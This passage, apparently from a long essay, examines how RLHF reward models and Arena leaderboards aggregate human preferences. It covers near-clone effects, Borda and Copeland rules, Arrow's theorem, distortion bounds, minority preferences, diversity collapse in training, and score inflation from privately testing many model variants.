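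Arena's weighting of votes offsets uneven sampling, but it can't determine which models should be in the pool. In RLHF, an answer is usually compared with other answers from the developer's own models, so its score depends partly on what else those models tend to produce. Sampling some match-ups more often than others can also make the ranking differ from Borda's.

### What near-clones do to the ranking

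Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer A to B, and the company adds B2, a near-clone of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still wins 60% of comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B2, so its Borda score rises to 0.70 and it overtakes A, even though no user has changed their mind about A and B.

| Options compared | A | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
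| B2 added, everyone prefers B to B2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B2 added, users split evenly between B and B2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The flip disappears if B and B2 split their head-to-head votes evenly. B overtakes A only if it wins more than 80% of the votes against B2, which seems high for two nearly identical options.

But near-clones can change the order even when they split evenly. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to C, 65% prefer C to B, and A and B tie. A's Borda score of 0.55 beats C's 0.525. After the company adds a near-clone of B that ties with it, C leads A by 0.567 to 0.533. C does better than A against B, and contests with B or its near-clone now make up two thirds of A's and C's averages instead of half.

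This matters because language models often produce near-clones. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give a few basic answers in many wordings, and the number of wordings depends as much on how the developer sampled the answers as on what people like. A company can also create near-clones on purpose by entering many variants of one model.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-clones of an answer can change the standard fit's results, and they propose a weighted fit instead. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together, and weight it by the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. The weighted fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers and ranks answers by a weighted average of their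 vote shares.

They illustrate the weights with a square that has answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-clone of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the new answer gets a weight of about 0.395 and the old one's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight of 0.42 is close to the old answer's original 0.375, and the other two weights barely change. Similarly, in the example with A, B and C, a near-clone of B would share B's weight, and A would stay ahead.

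The guarantee assumes that people divide almost evenly between almost identical answers. The example in which everyone prefers B to B2 violates this assumption. If A has half the weight and B and B2 have a quarter each, B still comes first. The weighting only raises the share B needs against B2 to come first, from 80% to 90%.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-clones, when art overtook it. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-clones. The researchers designed this data to show the problem, so we can't infer from it how often the problem occurs in practice. A developer who uses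 the weighted fit also has to decide what makes two answers similar, because the weights depend on that choice.

### How users judge near-clones on Arena

The best evidence on how people treat near-clones comes from a test of the Bradley–Terry assumption that one score per model is enough. If it is, A's record against B and B's record against C determine how often A should beat C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this using 1,799,991 Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled 17 pairs as versions of one model, 49 as different sizes from one generation, and 119 as other pairs from the same company.

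For each kind of pair, they estimated a multiplier on the gap between the two models' scores. A multiplier of 1 means that the higher-scoring model gets the same share of the vote against a related model as against an unrelated one with the same gap. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 55% of the vote to 57%, and a predicted 70% to 76%.

| Relation between the models | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
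|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same company, other generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

The 2025 figures come from a much smaller set of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Taken together, they differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.004), but the figure for each kind of pair is uncertain.

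Meta's Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%. A likely reason is that related models share most of their strengths and quirks, so a vote between them depends on their few differences. Voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues can't distinguish between the two explanations using Arena's data.

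The effect is modest. Versions of one model also tied more often, in 44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models. When the researchers counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Typical relatives are therefore probably far below the 80% that B needed against B2. The subtler harm from extra near-clones, which happens even with an even split, seems the more realistic worry.

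Correcting the scores for family relations between models hardly changed Arena's order. No model's score moved by more than 8 points, mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, since the scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The company would do better to have users compare the two versions directly. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 of these direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from the two versions' results against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes they used.

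### Cycles, and what Arrow's theorem implies

Since B wins the first example despite losing to A, a company might prefer to release the Condorcet winner, but sometimes there isn't one. In a primer on voting methods, Foley and Maskin (2025) describe three groups of voters: 35% rank the options X, Y, Z, 34% rank them Y, Z, X, and 31% rank them Z, X, Y. A 66% majority prefers X to Y, 69% prefer Y to Z, and 65% prefer Z to X. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle.

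Fitted scores can't represent a cycle, in which each answer beats the next and the last beats the first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where every win is by two votes to one. A two-to-one win requires a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08. But the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, whatever the scores are. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split in every contest. A developer who looked only at the scores might conclude that raters had no preference, although each pair had a clear winner. With the less symmetrical votes of X, Y and Z, the fit ranks Y first, by a Borda score of 0.515 to X's 0.505.

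Foley and Maskin report that cycles are rare in politics. Of 185 American elections with ranked ballots in which nobody had a first-round majority, all but two had a Condorcet winner. The usual explanation is that voters and candidates line up roughly from left to right. If every voter prefers candidates closer to their own position on that line, a Condorcet winner always exists. Chatbot answers differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, so there is less reason to expect them to fall on a single line. But Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that can represent cycles, and these predicted Arena votes barely better than plain scores did. Cycles seem to matter little among whole models averaged over many kinds of request, though they could matter more among the answers to a single divisive question.

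The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that problems of this kind are unavoidable. His theorem considers rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and it proves that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- The rule produces a ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
- No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.
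- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where they place any third option.

Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but it sometimes fails to produce a ranking because majority preferences can form a cycle. Fitted scores, if the computer can set them freely, meet the first three conditions, so they must violate the fourth. In the example with 51 and 49 users, suppose the 49 who ranked B, C, A now rank B, A, C. No user has changed their preference between A and B, but every user now prefers both to C. A's Borda score therefore rises to 0.755, and A overtakes B, which still has 0.745.

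Under the theorem, every rule fails for some possible set of votes, but a rule can still work well on the votes people actually cast. If one set of scores explains the votes, or if opinions lie along a line, majority voting and the fourth condition cause no problems. Arrow also considered only rules that use rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to a method that measures how strongly people feel, although such a method has to get honest answers. He also required a complete ranking, so a company has an easier task if it needs to pick only one version, or if it can choose among several at random, as maximal lotteries do.

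### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers train on majority labels instead of split votes, and that this changes the voting rule. A 51–49 split becomes a win for the majority's choice, so an option's average share of the labels is the fraction of rivals it beats. The fit then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule.

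In the opening example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A, the Condorcet winner, comes first. A also stays ahead of B when B2 is added. However, a win by two votes counts as much as a unanimous one. In a cycle such as X, Y, Z, each option wins one contest, so the rule ranks them equally.

Copeland's rule describes the extreme case, in which the label always matches the majority of all users. Real panels are small and often pick the minority's favourite by chance. With 51% support, A would win about 51.5% of the labels from panels of three, and B would still come first overall. A would need panels of about 460 raters to overtake B. If the split were 60 to 40, panels of five would be enough. The number of raters a developer hires for each comparison can therefore change the winner, even if users' opinions stay the same.

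### When everyone prefers the lower-ranked answer

A reward model that could set each answer's score freely would respect a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer does at least as well against every third option and wins their direct contest, so its Borda score is higher. But a real reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it computes every score from the answer's features with the same formula. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank a unanimously preferred answer below the other one.

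Their theorem covers reward models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Their example uses six answers, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that four are enough. In a similar case, suppose the reward model uses only an answer's length and clarity, each measured relative to answer C. Sixty raters like long, clear answers and care three times as much about clarity as about length. The other 40 want short answers and don't care about clarity.

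| Answer | Length | Clarity | Value to the 60 raters | Value to the 40 raters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

C2 is slightly shorter and slightly clearer than C. All 100 raters prefer C2, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is shorter. The Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of about 0.187 and clarity about 0.129. C2 loses more for being shorter than it gains for being clearer, so the fit ranks it below C.

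The comparisons with A and B cause this. They involve large differences between answers, so getting them wrong makes the fit much worse, and they determine both weights. The comparison between C2 and C has almost no influence because the differences are so small. If scores could be set independently, a developer could raise C2's alone, but here any change to a weight also changes the scores of A and B.

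In this example the harm is negligible because C2 is almost the same answer as C. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they don't estimate how often the failure occurs in deployed reward models. A large group of raters will also rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An answer could then be better on every principle and still get a lower reward.

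Switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that any rule for setting such weights breaks unanimity in some cases if it uses only the direction of each majority. They construct a rule that avoids this by adding every unanimous preference as a constraint. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, the simple weighted sum respects unanimity if comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all involve differences of the same size. Real preference data are far from meeting these conditions, but a developer could move closer to them by choosing which answers to compare.

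Giving the reward model more features can also increase its error. Dong and colleagues split this error into a part that comes from treating different answers as identical and a part that comes from votes no single score can fit. More features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because a model that distinguishes more answers also has to fit more of the cycles among them. In tests with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

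### The case for Borda's rule

Developers may have good reason to keep Borda's ranking. In the opening example, releasing A gives 49 users their last choice, while releasing B gives 49 users their first choice and 51 their second. Plenty of people would call B the better default, even though it loses a direct vote. Borda's rule tends to pick options that are acceptable to nearly everyone over options that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. This is a serious advantage for a product that has to serve hundreds of millions of people with one model. The standard complaint, which Halpern and colleagues also record, is that the rule rewards blandness, because an answer that nobody minds can beat a distinctive one that many people would have preferred.

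Maskin (2024), an economist at Harvard, gives a more formal defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that Arrow's fourth condition is too strict. The 49 users in the example who rank B, C, A put C between B and A, which suggests that they see a wide gap between the two. When they rank B, A, C instead, the gap is probably smaller. An observer who knows nothing else about the options should expect this on average, so where people place C is evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, and a good rule may use it. Rankings can show the strength of a preference only roughly, but Arrow's condition forbids using even this rough evidence.

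Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The collective order of X and Y may depend only on how each person orders them and on how many options that person ranks in between. This still rules out plurality voting, in which a third candidate can split the vote and let someone most people dislike win. Maskin then proves that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition along with several mild requirements, such as treating all voters and all options equally and never lowering an option because someone comes to like it more.

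The original proof assumes a continuum of voters, which approximates a very large electorate. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite electorates by also requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much. The number of candidates matters too. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, built rules for three candidates that satisfy the weaker condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda's. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that Borda's rule is the only one left when there are more than three candidates, provided that the rule treats voters alike and respects unanimity.

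Near-clones weaken this defence when the options are AI answers. In the example with B2, the 40 users who prefer B to A rank B, B2, A. Borda's rule now treats these users as if they cared more about the difference between B and A, only because someone added an option that lies between them. Maskin's inference works when the observer has no reason to distinguish between the options in advance, but a developer who knows that two answers are paraphrases has one. Merging or down-weighting near-clones before counting the votes would bring the data closer to what the argument assumes.

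Borda's rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 users who rank A, B, C pretend to prefer C to B, B's share against C falls from 100% to 49%. B's Borda score drops to 0.49, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.51. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can manipulate a reward model in this way. Foley and Maskin prefer Condorcet voting for political elections partly because a suitable rule for resolving cycles can make such tactics much less rewarding. A paid rater comparing two unlabelled answers has little to gain from lying, but a rater who has a stake in the result and can recognize a rival's answers by their style has the same motive as the 51 users.

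## How do minority preferences get lost?

A minority can lose out even if every user votes honestly and the company counts every vote correctly, and even under Borda's rule, which tends to favour options that few people mind. This can happen because one model has to set many behaviours at once, a vote doesn't record how much the voter cares, and training can turn a modest majority preference into nearly uniform answers.

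### One model, many behaviours

Suppose a company is deciding whether its model should open with a summary, use headings, and end with a follow-up question. It asks five users about each behaviour.

| User | Summary | Headings | Follow-up question | Decisions that go the user's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
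| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Result | 3 to 2 for | 3 to 2 for | 3 to 2 for | |

Every behaviour passes, so the company releases a model with all three. But users 1, 2 and 3 are each outvoted on two of the three behaviours. If the behaviours matter equally to these users, they would all prefer a model with none of the behaviours, and that model would win a direct vote by 3 to 2.

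Anscombe's paradox occurs when more than half of the voters disagree with the majority's decision on more than half of the issues. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits it to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, and *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) illustrates it with five voters and three issues.

Developers decide on behaviours separately to some extent, as OpenAI did with its adjustments to GPT-4o. An A/B test of the merged candidate would reveal the paradox, because three of the five users would prefer the old version. But the test wouldn't show which version to release instead, and twenty yes-or-no behaviours can be combined in more than a million ways. In this example, every combination loses to at least one other. The model with only summaries beats the model with none of the behaviours by 3 to 2, the model with none beats the model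 with all three by 3 to 2, and the model with all three beats the summaries-only model by 2 to 1, with two users indifferent.

The paradox can't happen if the majorities across the issues average at least three quarters of the voters. For more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues, more than a quarter of all their wishes would have to go unmet, and majorities of that size leave at most a quarter unmet. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), the paradox also can't happen if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. Users 1 and 2 don't meet this condition, because they disagree on two issues out of three.

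Bundling traits can hurt a minority even without Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority loses. The amount of harm depends on whether the same people keep losing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style. If 60% of users are in the majority on each trait and their preferences on the traits are independent, only 6.4% lose on all three. If their preferences are perfectly correlated, the same 40% lose every time. Both cases give the company three 60–40 results, so it can only tell them apart by checking how each user voted across the traits.

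### Strong preferences and weak ones

Suppose model A writes dense, idiomatic English and model B writes plainly. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5 to the 70% of users who read English easily. The other 30% are still learning the language and can barely follow A, so A is worth 0.1 to them and B is worth 0.9.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
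| 30% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average welfare | 0.45 | 0.62 |

If everyone votes for the model that serves them better, A wins 70 to 30. But releasing B instead would leave each person in the majority only 0.1 worse off and each person in the minority 0.8 better off.

The company can't detect this from the vote. In a different population, the 70% might get 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B, while the 30% get 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B. A would again win by 70 to 30, but this time it would also be much better on average, at 0.78 to 0.25.

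Real users are less consistent, and their inconsistency helps. Someone who only slightly prefers A will sometimes pick B, while someone who can't follow A will hardly ever pick it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, capture this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each user separately:

probability that a user picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A to the user − value of B to the user)))

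The sharpness parameter, β, measures how reliably users pick the option that is worth more to them. When β is 0, they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. When β is 4.6, a user comparing a perfect answer with a worthless one picks the worthless one 1% of the time.

With that sharpness, members of the majority in the example pick A only 61% of the time, because they gain so little from it. Members of the minority pick B about 98% of the time, so B wins the vote 56 to 44. A would win only if members of the majority picked it more than about 71% of the time.

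So votes can partly reflect how strong a preference is, but not in proportion to its strength. At a sharpness of 4.6, a preference of 0.1 raises a user's chance of picking the better answer from 50% to 61%. A preference ten times as strong raises it to 99%, only about four times as large an increase. Many weak preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones, even when the strong ones add up to more welfare.

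If a user's chance of picking A over B increased linearly with how much more they valued A, the average difference in welfare could be calculated exactly from A's win rate. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other relationship, two populations can produce the same win rate and still differ in welfare.

Collecting votes from more people doesn't stop minority preferences from getting lost if each person votes once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies what happens when the same user repeats the same comparison, which reveals how consistently, and so how strongly, that user prefers one option. Arena's early data contained few such repeats. In January 2024 it had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

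### How much welfare can a vote lose?

Researchers measure the possible loss with distortion:

distortion of a rule = the largest possible value of (average welfare under the best option) / (average welfare under the option the rule picks)

The largest value is taken over all populations of users that fit the assumptions. Gölz and colleagues assume that values lie between 0 and 1, that users choose according to the formula above, and that the number of votes grows without limit, so any remaining loss comes from what votes leave out rather than from a small sample. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option, while 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the welfare they could have had. In the example with A and B, picking A gives a ratio of 0.62 to 0.45, or about 1.38.

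If each user makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At a sharpness of 4.6, the bound is about 2.34, which means that a very weak preference moves the vote 2.34 times as much per unit of welfare as the strongest possible preference. The maximal lottery, which picks among the options at random with carefully chosen probabilities, achieves this bound.

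Borda's rule does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and that at high sharpness it can be close to β, about twice the best possible. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives an upper limit of twice the expression when users rank all the options. This is lower than the square when users choose a worthless answer over a perfect one less than about 2% of the time. The table uses whichever limit is lower.

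| Errors between a perfect and a worthless answer | β | No rule can guarantee less than | Borda's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

The numbers get worse as users become more reliable because the votes stop showing how strongly users prefer one answer to another. A user who always picks the better answer does so whether the difference is trivial or huge.

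The proof that no rule can do better relies on a minority with an intense preference. At a sharpness of 4.6, suppose about 10.5% of users get a welfare of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other. The remaining 89.5% get 0.05 from each ordinary answer and 0 from the special one. Every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly. When the special answer is compared with an ordinary one, the minority almost always picks the special answer, while the majority picks the ordinary one a little more than half the time. The special answer produces an average welfare of about 0.105 and each ordinary one about 0.045, but the votes can't be used to identify which answer is special.

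This population is strange because nearly nine in ten users get almost nothing from any answer. The theorem proves that a loss of this size is possible, but Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the welfare loss from deployed models. That would require knowing how much users gain from different answers, as well as which ones they pick.

Training can do worse than choosing freely from a list, because the penalty for drifting keeps a model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most users love answer C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, and the minority's votes make B do slightly better against C than A does. But the starting model almost never writes C, and the penalty prevents training from changing that. RLHF therefore pushes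 the model towards B, which gives the majority nothing.

When some pairs of models are compared more often than others, the loss can grow without limit in contrived cases. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern about Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. Arena's weighting of votes should reduce the problem.

### Guarantees for each group

Even a rule with a distortion of 1, which always picks the model with the highest average satisfaction, wouldn't protect a minority. If 90% of users get 0.9 from model A and 0.5 from model B, while the other 10% get nothing from A and 0.8 from B, the rule picks A because its average is 0.81 and B's is 0.53.

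In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026) measure distortion separately for each group, comparing what its members receive with the best single answer, or random mix of answers, for that group. Their method lets the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. This is harder when groups overlap, because a user who is elderly, a nurse and a Spanish speaker belongs to three groups but gets only one answer. If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could simply train on each one separately.

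Their algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and combines the mixes for the user's groups. Each training user makes one comparison, which updates the mixes of all of that user's groups. With enough data, every group named in advance gets the same guarantee that the best rule gives the whole population, so at a sharpness of 4.6 no group's distortion is above about 2.34. The number of training users needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

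The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. If almost all of them share a favourite answer and the drift penalty allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If people's preferences are unrelated to their group, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34. A developer who groups users by age would therefore gain little if their preferences differ by profession instead.

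The researchers tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using held-out ratings to measure welfare. With their method, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same mix. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single mix for that group would have given it 28% more welfare than it got. That loss is far smaller than the worst cases in the theorems, but choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot can write. The guarantee covers only groups that someone has named and that the system can recognize.

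### How training narrows the answers

As the formula for RLHF showed, training can turn a 60–40 vote into nearly uniform answers. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, a 51–49 split is enough to cause this, because the majority's answer has a slightly higher reward and the model earns the most reward by giving that answer every time.

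The penalty introduces a different bias, because it pulls the model towards whatever it wrote before. At a pressure of 1, the trained model's share of one answer out of two is

(starting share × share of raters) / (the same product added up over both answers)

If 60% of raters prefer an answer with caveats but the starting model writes one only 5% of the time, the trained model writes one about 7% of the time, even if the reward model has learned the 60–40 split perfectly. In this case, the majority's preference is lost because of the text the model originally learned from.

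Xiao and colleagues looked for this bias in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two answers to the same prompt, the starting model often assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. This gap probably overstates the effect on opinions, because the exact text of a longer answer is less likely simply because it has more words, and a model can express the same view in many ways.

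One proposed fix replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, which in theory makes the model give answers in proportion to the reward model's preferences. The first version made OPT-1.3B produce garbled text, because nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense that the reward model never learned to score. A version restricted to plausible text reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

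I would not assume, however, that matching proportions helps users.

If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a model that always gives short answers satisfies 60% of users and never satisfies the rest. If the model instead chooses at random, giving short answers 60% of the time, users get the kind they want only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This spreads the unwanted answers more evenly, but users who want long answers still get short ones 60% of the time.

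Recent measurements confirm that training narrows answers, though votes aren't the main cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from every stage of training. The researchers drew 16 answers to each request and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

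| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating example answers | Training on preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most diversity while learning to imitate examples, before any training on preferences. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, which may explain why it lost so much at this stage. Some of the preference data for Instruct came from a GPT model's judgements, so these figures don't show how training on human votes would have affected diversity. On requests from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial topics, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity.

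Comparing answers in pairs is a poor way to detect this loss of diversity. In creative writing, both versions lost 63% of their diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A judge who sees only two stories can't tell that the next hundred will be much the same. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) likewise found that models trained to follow instructions wrote less varied stories than their base models, and that larger models had less variety than smaller ones in most tests.

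It is harder to say how uniform the answers are in absolute terms. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity may therefore come from the answers responding to the same request.

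Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. People might well make the same comparison, but neither team collected human answers to check. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so less common answers are often still available to a user who knows to ask. Users with unusual preferences mainly lose a default that suits them, and they have to do extra work to get what others receive automatically.

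Narrowing can also affect the next round of votes, because raters can only vote on the answers they see, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found gaps in those answers. Reward models may then handle the remaining disagreements poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements per example and found that reward models tracked human ratings less well where raters' preferences diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

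### Which groups are served worse?

The available evidence is mostly about whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Gârbacea cites two studies. In the first, by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, models' answers correlated more closely with the opinions of liberal, educated and Western populations than with those of other groups, by up to 0.3 points. In the second, by Durmus and colleagues in 2024, models' answers agreed less with the opinions of people in the Global South than with those of people in Western countries. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

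A model can serve people well without sharing their opinions, especially on tasks like fixing spreadsheets. The shortage of traditional and security-minded answers that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found is closer to what users experience than a difference of opinion is. None of these studies isolates the effect of counting votes. The text a model learned from, the examples it imitated and the developer's rules could each produce the same gaps.

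### Should some minority preferences lose?

Some preferences rest on a mistake. A user who wants to hear that antibiotics cure colds may be in the minority, but a model that stops saying so has improved. Some of the diversity that training removes consists of wrong answers like this one. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with verifiable answers to measure how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety had come from wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so training had mostly removed variety among correct answers.

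Other preferences harm people who have no vote. A user may badly want help tracking a former partner's movements, and weighting preferences by intensity would make that one count for more. Average welfare has the same defect if it covers only users, because it leaves out the former partner. This is a serious objection to simply replacing votes with a measure of how much users care.

The fact that some minority preferences are mistaken or harmful is a weak defence of majority voting, because a group's size is a poor guide to whether its preference is one of them. A 30% minority who are still learning English would produce the same vote count as a 30% minority who want false reassurance about their health. A majority can also want false reassurance, and the vote would then select it.

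Gârbacea proposes setting safety limits for every user and accommodating differences within them. A developer who does this rules out an answer because of what it says or does, before counting how many people like it. People will disagree about where the limits belong, particularly on religion, politics and risks that users take only with their own lives. But they will then be arguing about reasons, and the limits hold even when most users would vote against them.

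Within those limits, a minority can still lose fairly. If the English learners in the example gained only 0.1 from plain writing and everyone else lost 0.4, model A would be the better single choice. The objection to the 70 to 30 vote is that it favors model A regardless of how much each group gains or loses.

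## How easily can a public leaderboard be distorted?

Even a fair vote count can fail minorities, and the companies that build the models can also influence which votes take place on a public leaderboard and which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, and concluded that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on Arena. They began asking questions in 2024, when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

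### Testing many variants and publishing one score

Companies could run several of Arena's pre-release tests at once and publish only one score. To find out who did this, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. They found no variants from academic labs. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so these counts are approximate, and the period happened to include a big Meta launch.

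Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Every score contains some random error, because a different set of users would have voted a little differently, and the highest of many scores probably had a lucky error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then

expected excess of the best score = c × standard error

A company that tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score can expect that score to exceed the model's true quality by about c standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the error in one score, and c is the expected highest value when one number is drawn at random from a standard bell curve for each variant. For 27 variants, c is 2.00, so the published score would be about two standard errors too high.

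When a model faces equally strong opponents and 35% of votes are ties, the standard error of its rating is about 280 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. This is 8.9 points after 1,000 votes and 5.1 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | c | Expected excess at 1,000 votes each | Expected excess at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 points | 3 points |
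| 10 | 1.54 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20 points | 12 points |

An extra 18 points corresponds to fewer than 3 additional votes in 100 against an equal opponent. But only 7 points separated the top two models on the text leaderboard in November 2026, so an 18-point gain from luck could easily decide first place.

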